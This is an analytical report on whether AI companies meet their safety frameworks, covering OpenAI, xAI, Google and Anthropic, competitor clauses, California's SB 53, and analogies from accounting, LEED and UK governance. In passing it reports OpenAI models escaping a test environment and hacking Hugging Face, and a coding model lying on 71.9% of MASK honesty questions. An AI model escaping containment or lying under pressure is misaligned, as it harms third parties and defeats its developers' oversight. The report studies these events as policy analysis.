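The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The attack makes the February defence much harder to use for the newer models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

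In September the Midas Project made a further allegation about a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. The dispute may depend on whether a company that promises to assign a tier also has to publish it.

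California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the July attack and similar incidents. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. Its first page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, so a court could rule on the whole case without deciding what a High rating required in February.

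### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A numerical limit should leave less room for argument than a word like "High". The Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025 made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025).

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures how often a model lies under pressure. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it has a reason to lie. In an invented example, a tester asks whether a drug can cause headaches, and the model answers that it can. The tester then tells the model to act as a spokesman for the drug's maker, and a customer asks the same question. If the model now denies the side effect, it has lied. A model that wrongly believed the drug could not cause headaches and said so both times would count as honest, because the test compares a model's statements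 with its beliefs, not with the facts.

The limit is lenient, since a model that lied on 499 of the 1,000 questions would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

A week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. The model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

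The limit in xAI's framework could be read strictly, as covering every system the company deploys, or leniently, as covering only general assistants. The framework refers simply to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models where it states the limit. xAI could point to the opening section, which describes the document's thresholds as ones that it "may utilize", but that wording, taken literally, would mean that the limit never bound the company.

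xAI may have had a reasonable point about the test itself. A coding tool seldom has to speak for a drug company, so its MASK score may reveal little about how it behaves at work. But that would be a reason to write an exemption into the framework before the release. Gallagher also argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. The case is disputed, but it looks closer to a breach than OpenAI's does.

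### Why a score of 49% proves little

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score just inside the limit. Gallagher calls the figure of 49% an "honesty rate", which seems to be a slip, because LLM Stats' *MASK*, a public leaderboard, gives the model 51% for honesty. On this clause, the release was at the floor, or within a point of it.

One result can't establish that xAI adjusted the model until it just passed, partly because the measurement isn't precise enough. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The model's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 52%, so a company aiming for 49% would have had trouble hitting it.

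A company that never aimed at the limit would sometimes land close to it by chance. Suppose that 20% of companies tune their models to such limits and that 60% of the models they release score between 46% and 50%, compared with 20% of passing models from other companies. With these invented numbers, a score of 49% raises the probability that the company tuned its model from 20% to about 43%. That is enough to justify a closer look, but tuning is still less likely than not.

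The release of Grok Code Fast 1 also counts slightly against tuning. xAI had already deployed one model far over the limit, so it evidently didn't think a high score had to stop a release.

A series of results would be better evidence. If many of a company's models scored between 46% and 50% and hardly any scored between 50% and 54%, chance would be a poor explanation. Internal records of repeated testing and retraining would be better still. A consistent series may be hard to assemble for xAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for one of the company's later models, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", whose scores may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

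### Narrow scope at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Companies can extend existing bug bounty programmes to keep their 2023 White House promise to reward reports of flaws. A lenient reading of the promise only requires paying for some flaws in AI products, while a strict reading includes the flaws most specific to AI, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

A year after the first companies signed, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks and ways of getting a model to help with misuse. All three were doing the least that the commitment allowed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, as saying that even a bounty that excludes many issues with models "arguably complies with the commitment". He seems to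 be right, because the commitment mentions unsafe behaviour only as an example of the weaknesses that companies should reward people for reporting, and the option to extend an existing programme doesn't specify which flaws the programme has to cover.

OpenAI's programme excluded all issues with its models, which Stein-Perlman considered a failure to meet the commitment. OpenAI said at the time that a bug bounty suits separate faults that engineers can fix one by one, and that problems with a model's behaviour are seldom like that. This is a fair description of jailbreaks, because a patch for one phrasing often leaves many others working, but it is a better argument for a different kind of scheme than for leaving model behaviour out. OpenAI's practice seems to have changed by February 2026, when it listed its bug bounty among the ways it expected to find and deal with jailbreaks of GPT-5.3-Codex.

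Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention that ability. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a step towards self-replication.

Google faced a separate complaint in 2026 about the scope of its safety framework, which commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that takes longer to reason. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations.

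A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If Google carried out the further evaluations, it probably complied, because the clause as Gallagher quotes it requires evaluation but not publication. Outsiders have only Google's word that it carried them out, so this case is disputed too.

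### Anthropic's early use of ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 had stronger protection against theft of the model's weights than ASL-2, and stricter measures to stop people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

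Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. It explained that it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for this one, and that it needed to study the question further.

Anthropic's use of ASL-3 protections is a well-known example of a company doing more than it had to, but the policy's wording makes it less clear-cut. Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. So if Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, ASL-3 was the minimum the policy allowed.

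The weaker option was to decide that the evidence was good enough to rule the danger out. Anthropic judged its own evidence, and outsiders would have found that decision hard to challenge. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, later described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Anthropic was unsure whether it could rule the danger out for Claude Opus 4, and it chose the stricter safeguards over the weakest decision it could have defended.

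OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no general rule requiring a High rating whenever the company can't rule one out, and leaves the decision to overall judgement. OpenAI's precaution is less well known than Anthropic's, but it is therefore at least as clear an example of a company doing more than the minimum its commitments allow.

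### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

Anthropic's decision not to sell its strongest model to the public is the clearest case of a company doing more than its policy required. By Anthropic's own account, the policy would have allowed a general release. The restriction may also have helped the company commercially. It attracted a lot of attention, brought Anthropic closer to some large customers, and reduced the risk that people would blame the company for an attack carried out with the model.

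Restricting access can meet a commitment without exceeding it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced hacking abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI had already promised in its framework to have safeguards against misuse for models rated High, and the framework lists trusted access as one possible safeguard, as Fortune (2026) noted at the launch. The scheme was therefore one way of keeping that promise.

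### Cost, visibility and pressure

The table compares how much the stronger conduct cost, or would have cost, and how easily outsiders could have seen it. The costs are estimates based on what each option involves, because none of the companies published figures.

| Case | Cost of the stronger conduct | Would outsiders have seen it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, misalignment safeguards | Limits on staff use of a new coding tool | Hardly, since it concerned internal use | Disputed |
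| Grok Code Fast 1, MASK limit | More training or a later release | Yes, from the published score | Disputed, closer to a breach |
| Bug bounties, 2024 | Payments and staff time for many reports | Yes, from the programme's rules | At the floor for three companies |
| Deep Think update | New evaluations before launch | Only if Google published them | Disputed |
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Security work and some refusals of harmless requests | Yes, because Anthropic announced it | At the floor or above it |
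| Claude Mythos Preview | Lost public sales | Yes, because Anthropic announced it | Above the floor |

Cost doesn't separate the two groups well. Holding back Mythos Preview was probably the most expensive choice in the table, while paying for jailbreak reports would have cost Google or Microsoft very little compared with their revenue.

Visibility explains the cases somewhat better. Anthropic announced both of its decisions and could expect credit for them. If OpenAI had delayed its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex until it had better safeguards, hardly anyone outside the company would have known. But xAI's score and the bug bounty rules were also public, and that didn't lead those companies to do more. Visibility probably matters only when enough customers, employees or officials care whether a company does more.

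Competitive pressure could explain some of the cases. GPT-5.3-Codex was part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding, according to Nolan, so delays and restrictions would have been unusually damaging to the company. A company that is well ahead of its rivals, as Anthropic seemed to be with Mythos Preview, loses less by waiting.

The type of danger may also matter. Anthropic's two decisions and OpenAI's precautionary ratings all addressed the risk of people misusing a model. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned a model that might itself act against its developer. OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity work had so far focused mainly on misuse, and in February 2026 it may have thought a model was unlikely to act against it. That would also explain why OpenAI was cautious about one clause and lenient about another in the same release, which is hard to explain by general carefulness or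 carelessness.

### Which cases become public

These cases are not a fair sample of what companies do. The Midas Project, which looks for violations, raised or publicised every dispute, and Anthropic publicised its own stricter decisions. When a company simply does what it promised, both watchdogs and its own press office have little to write about.

Disputed decisions can be heavily overrepresented in the public record. Suppose companies make 100 decisions under their frameworks, of which 20 are open to dispute. If journalists report half of those 20 but only one in 20 of the rest, the public hears about ten disputed decisions and four others. Disputed decisions then make up about 71% of reported cases but 20% of all decisions.

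The bias can also penalise caution. The Midas Project could bring its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had rated the model High without being sure it had to. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, that clause would not have required safeguards against misalignment, and there would have been no gap between OpenAI's framework and its conduct to report.

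## Do strict commitments last when rivals do less?

A company that chooses the stricter option may lose customers to rivals that choose the weaker one. To address this, some safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which ties the company's safeguards to those of its rivals. The company can then lower its minimum safeguards without breaching or revising its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic instead revised its policy, dropping a promise to hold back dangerous models regardless of what its rivals did.

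### How a competitor clause works

The clause rests on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks used rivals' models as a baseline, explicitly or by implication. The reasoning has four steps:

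1. A rival releases a model with similar dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards.
2. The company satisfies itself that both of those things are true.
3. It judges that people who want to do harm can already use the rival's model, so weakening its own safeguards would add little risk.
4. Its own requirement falls, and a release that would have been a breach now complies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets several conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also has to announce the adjustment, stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and give outsiders evidence that it has done so. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, but outsiders would at least know that it had adjusted its safeguards.

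Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still allowed itself to lower a model's security level if the model's capabilities weren't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that had weaker security.

Meta's February 2025 framework gets a similar result from how it defines its critical threshold. A model reaches the threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If the definition is read literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither would reach the threshold, because the scenario could still occur with the other company's model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

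They compared the versions in force in October 2025, and gave no example of a company lowering its safeguards under such a clause.

### Does matching a rival really add little risk?

The argument is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, a second may not matter much. But Williams and colleagues point out that this is true only if the terrorist knows about the riskier model and can easily switch to it. Using both models together must also give no extra help, which they consider unlikely.

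Accidents are different because they increase with the number of users. Suppose weak safeguards lead to one serious case of bad medical advice per 100,000 users. A small rival with 10 million users would cause 100 cases. If a market leader with 200 million users matched those safeguards, it would cause another 2,000, and the rival's 100 cases would do little to justify them. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster and together carry about a 2% chance.

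A company may also misjudge a rival. Developers struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, and they know much less about a rival's. Some safeguards are secret, and others don't show up in a model's behaviour. Commercial pressure pushes the company towards concluding that the rival is more dangerous and less careful than it really is.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that other industries would accept the argument. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

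### How three companies can end up at the bottom

Suppose companies A, B and C have equally capable models, and their safeguards score 9, 7 and 4 out of 10. Each has a simple competitor clause that lets it match the weakest rival. If they judge one another accurately, A and B drop to 4 and the process stops there. C's level becomes the standard for all three, even though C hasn't persuaded anyone that 4 is enough.

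If each company underestimates its rivals' safeguards by one point, the process doesn't stop at 4:

| Round | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | A and B think C is at 3 and match that | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | C thinks A and B are at 2 and matches that | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | A and B think C is at 1 and match that | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | C thinks A and B are at 0 and matches that | 1 | 1 | 0 |
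| 5 | A and B match C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would help if all three companies adopted it. Suppose each company must stay one point above its estimate of the rival's score. If their estimates are accurate, A and B stop at 5 and C stays at 4. If they underestimate one another by one point, all three stop at 4, but if they underestimate by two points, all three fall to 1. The margin has to be at least as large as the error, and OpenAI's clause doesn't specify a margin.

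A fixed minimum, set by law or by a promise that didn't depend on rivals, would also stop the slide. Better information would too, because companies that let a trusted third party inspect their safeguards would misjudge one another by less.

None of these measures deals with slower erosion, in which every adjustment is small enough to seem harmless. If three companies make ten adjustments each, and every adjustment raises total risk by 2%, total risk ends up about 81% higher. A company could avoid this by measuring every change against the risk on a fixed date instead of the risk after the last adjustment, but none of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote requires that.

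In the example, companies use every permission they have, but real companies may not. A company with cautious customers could stay at 9. Lowering safeguards could also expose a company to lawsuits, because it would struggle to argue that a harm was unforeseeable if it had once taken precautions against it.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's original promise of September 2023 was much stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. The only exception based on rivals' behavior was an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

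Version 2.0 widened that exception in October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic loosened other rules in the same period. It disclosed on its policy page that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

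Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said the three-month deadline had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. Those reasons are plausible, but changing a security standard eight days before first having to meet it looks bad, even if the change was right.

### What version 3 removed and added

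Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise to hold back with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current.

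| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a dangerous capability aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| A rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards | Anthropic may have no duty to delay |
| Public reporting | Summaries of its assessments | A detailed risk report every three to six months |
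| Outside checks | Expert input and a yearly review of procedure | A yearly review of procedure, and outside review of some risk reports |

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers competitive situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall level of protection. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

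A single careless competitor with a highly capable model is enough to remove both duties to delay, because Anthropic would then no longer be clearly ahead and could no longer say that all its competitors are careful.

Anthropic also has more freedom than OpenAI when it is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival's are weaker, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

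Version 3.4 is stricter than version 2.2 in one respect. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. The older clause would have let it lower them. If an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps appoint the directors. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and how that affected its decision.

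When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it must either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The weaker option is therefore to change the safeguard and report the change later.

The reports give outsiders more to argue with than a promise did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case about misaligned models claim by claim and lists ways it could be wrong, such as models having stronger covert abilities than the company believes. METR, which had access to the unredacted text, reviewed the section on AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought the public version understated how much AI progress had sped up, and calculated from the private figures that it had accelerated by a factor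 of 1.97, compared with Anthropic's threshold of 2.

The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with its bug bounties, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

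### The case for promising less

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. First, its tests couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

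Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It rejected that option because such a definition would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This seems right, since a promise to stop unless the safeguards are adequate does little to constrain a company that can decide that whatever it has is adequate.

Holden Karnofsky described pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. That pressure is a reason to be wary of tying a pause to a test result, because the people who run the test know that an honest answer could force the company to pause. Loosening the link may produce more candid assessments, but it also means that the company does less when an assessment is alarming.

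Anthropic argues more broadly that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise in advance, which is more honest than breaking it later, but nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

The argument depends on how much influence a company loses when it falls behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic raises standards elsewhere by attracting job candidates with its safety practices and asking those who join to tell the companies they turned down why. He concedes in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds to that concession. If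 a company can set an example from second place, it loses less influence by pausing than Anthropic's argument suggests. He also calls the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate".

### Moved goalposts

Critics of the rewrite say Anthropic changed its rules just as they were about to constrain it. The expert panel for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index also criticised several leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause. The history of competitor clauses fits that criticism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clauses in their first frameworks and added them in 2025, and Anthropic widened its own in 2024.

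Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test of the charge, because the company kept changing it as its models improved. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. That made the threshold harder to reach, and a critic might have expected Anthropic never to reach it.

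But on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This is good evidence that it hadn't rewritten the definition just to avoid meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, though, and the day before the filing Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold itself.

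Version 2.2, like version 3.4, had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its general rule was not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, unless Anthropic used its competitor clause. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold leads to a list of security projects, more monitoring of AI development inside the company and further reports. It requires a delay only if one of the competitive situations applies.

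An unreliable promise could still have been worth keeping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promise to pause would prevent 100 units of harm if Anthropic honoured it but had only a 20% chance of lasting until it was needed, while a promise to publish reports would prevent 10 units and had a 90% chance. The promise to pause would then prevent 20 units on average and the promise to publish 9. The reports would be the better choice only if the pause promise had less than a 9% chance of lasting, and Anthropic could have made both promises. This calculation leaves out the harm that a false promise does if it persuades lawmakers that they needn't act.

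Every version of Anthropic's policy has the same weakness, which is that changes require no advance notice. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. A government that relied on the promise to pause could have lost it without warning.

### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic has since slowed down when its policy didn't require it. In November 2026 it announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve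 safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a good part of a typical lead nine months after dropping the promise that might have forced it to. In this case, a company did more than its weakened commitment required.

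Anthropic's measures are weaker evidence about the future. Outsiders can't easily check when a company had planned to start training a model, and Anthropic alone decides when the pause on releases ends. Amodei also presented the measures as a demonstration of the legislation he wants, so they may have been easier to justify when Congress was likely to act. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company sometimes does the right thing at substantial cost and at other times deeply disappoints him.

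### Do laws encourage companies to promise less?

The law can also give companies a reason to cut back their promises. California's SB 53 allows penalties for large developers that break their own frameworks, so a company that promises less has fewer promises it can be penalised for breaking. For example, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers for new models only because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework had promised them.

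Anthropic's rewrite came five months after SB 53 became law, which fits this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI also each set out their legal duties in a separate document, which Anthropic calls its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company could use this arrangement to keep its ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

The separate documents could have innocent explanations. Anthropic notes that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, whereas its own policy uses the term in its plain meaning. Keeping the documents separate may not offer much legal protection anyway, because California is suing OpenAI under unfair competition law for failing to follow its own policies.

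Other evidence counts against the claim. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all loosened their frameworks between October 2024 and April 2025, before SB 53 became law, although they may have expected something like it. Google DeepMind removed its most open-ended line about competitors in the same month SB 53 passed. Anthropic also added duties after the law was in place. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to demand external reviews, and in July it required itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. A company trying to minimise its legal exposure would have had little reason to do either.

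The fines are too small to explain much. If a company thought it had a 5% chance each year of accidentally breaking a promise, it would expect a $1 million penalty to cost it an average of $50,000 a year. Bad publicity and lawsuits could cost far more, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks those too.

SB 53 probably has opposite effects on different companies. It requires large developers to publish a framework, so any that had none must now do more. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had failed to publish one. A company that already had a demanding framework might respond by cutting it back. It would be better to test this by comparing successive versions of frameworks from companies that SB 53 covers and companies it doesn't than by looking at the dates of a few revisions, although competition and the EU's rules also changed over the same period.

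Legal liability can also make a company disclose more. In its prospectus of 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it amended the prospectus to admit that this had already happened. The third version, on 10 November, announced the threshold. Securities law punishes misleading statements and omissions, so a company can't protect itself just by saying less. It can do so under SB 53, which mostly holds a company to what it chose to promise.

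## What happened in other fields that offered a strong and a weak path?

The record for AI commitments covers a few dozen companies over about three years. Other fields have offered a strong and a weak path for much longer, and some have far better data, either because they involve thousands of choices or because a law required companies to publish the results.

### A free choice between two accounting methods

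Since 2005, listed companies in the EU have had to prepare their group accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). For property, plant and equipment, the standards allow a company to record an asset either at what it paid, minus wear, or at its current value, known as fair value, updated every few years. For example, a factory that cost €10 million and loses €0.5 million of that each year would be recorded at €6 million after eight years under the first method. If a buyer would pay €9 million for it at that point, it would be recorded at about €9 million under fair value.

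Which method is weaker depends on what the reader of the accounts needs. A bank that wants to know what it could recover by selling the factory would prefer fair value. An investor who suspects the managers of making their accounts look too good may prefer cost, because the purchase price is on record, while the value of a used factory is an estimate. The cost method is also usually cheaper to apply, since nobody has to value the factory again.

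*Does fair value accounting for non-financial assets pass the market test?* (Christensen and Nikolaev, 2013) examined whether companies use fair value for these assets when regulators let them choose. Of the 1,508 British and German companies studied, 3.3% did, according to *IFRS*, a research review by Becker, Bischof and Daske (2021). Two smaller studies in the same review found rates of 2.5% among 447 companies and 8.2% among 207.

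Nearly every company took the cheaper option, but Christensen and Nikolaev don't treat this as shirking. Companies tended to use fair value where they could get reliable values at low cost and where those values helped show how the business was performing. They seem to have been judging whether the extra information was worth the money. The argument is reasonable for accounts, because the investors and lenders who read them have money at stake and can press for the other method.

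For crops grown for sale, the standards instead require fair value and allow cost only when a company can't estimate fair value reliably. Becker and colleagues report that companies very rarely use cost there. The assets themselves explain some of the contrast, since wheat has a market price, which a used factory often lacks. Still, companies seldom used cost when they needed a reason, even though they mostly chose it when they were free to.

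### Public names for each level

The US Green Building Council runs LEED, a rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. Builders earn points for features such as water efficiency, the modelled performance of the outer shell and educational initiatives. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examines versions of LEED in which a new building could earn up to 69 points. It needed 26 for basic certification, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

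If builders cared only about how a building performed, the number of buildings should change gradually from one score to the next. Among the study's 5,238 projects, it jumped wherever a new level began:

| Level | Buildings one point short | Buildings with exactly enough points |
|---|---|---|
| Silver (33) | 66 | 494 |
| Gold (39) | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum (52) | 1 | 65 |

To estimate how many buildings scored higher because of the labels, Matisoff and colleagues left out the scores next to each threshold, fitted a smooth curve to the rest and compared it with the actual counts. In their more cautious estimate, 798 more buildings than expected had the lowest score in a level, and 215 more had the next score up. Together, these make up about 19% of all projects. Leaving out more scores around each threshold raises the share to about 27%. They conclude that 15–20% of the buildings scored higher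 than they would have without the labels. As a check, they tested for a similar jump at 43 points, where no level begins, and found no significant one.

It is harder to tell from the curve whether the labels raised or lowered a particular building's score. A builder who could have reached 43 points has little reason to pay for the last four once Gold is secure, so some of the buildings at 39 might otherwise have scored higher. The near-absence of buildings one point short suggests that many others would have scored lower, so the labels probably had both effects.

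The counts also show minimal compliance directly, which is hard to measure for AI companies. About 25% of the buildings (1,325) scored exactly the minimum for the level they earned, but fewer than 5% (243) scored exactly the 26 points needed for any certification. If 26 had been the only pass mark, more builders might have stopped there, but these data can't prove it, and they exclude owners who never applied.

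Non-profits also sought labels. By the same measure, the effect was 21.9% for non-profits and 18.3% for businesses. Non-profits depend on donors and other supporters, who may care about a Gold plaque as much as tenants do.

### Comply or explain

A listed company in the UK can follow the national corporate governance code or explain why it hasn't. Under the code, for example, different people should serve as chair and chief executive, but a company can combine the two jobs if it gives its reasons. Departing from the code isn't always the weak path, since a company may have a good reason for an unusual arrangement. But a company with no good reason can also depart from the code, and only has to write a paragraph explaining itself.

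An early version of *Corporate governance in the UK* sets out the usual argument for this design, which is that companies will adopt the spirit of the code, whereas a statute would encourage them to tick boxes and leave no room for sensible exceptions. The published version (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) tested how the design worked at 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations. An invented example is "the board believes the present arrangement suits the company's needs", which would fit any company and any provision. The study also identified problems with monitoring and enforcement.

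*More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, later found that 94% of companies in 2014 complied with all of the code's provisions, or all but one or two. That figure is only partly reassuring, because the one or two exceptions could be the provisions that would have constrained the company most. It could also reflect the box-ticking that the code's designers wanted to avoid, if boards found it easier to conform than to defend a sensible exception.

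Sir Win Bischoff, then the council's chairman, made a stronger argument for the system, saying that flexibility had made it possible to set more demanding standards than hard rules would have allowed. Suppose a compulsory rule could require only a 5 out of 10, because some companies can't do more, while a code with an exit could set the standard at 8. If companies score 2 when they use the exit, the code produces a higher average than the rule as long as more than half of them follow it. The average is 7.4 if 90% follow the code, but only 4.4 if 40% do.

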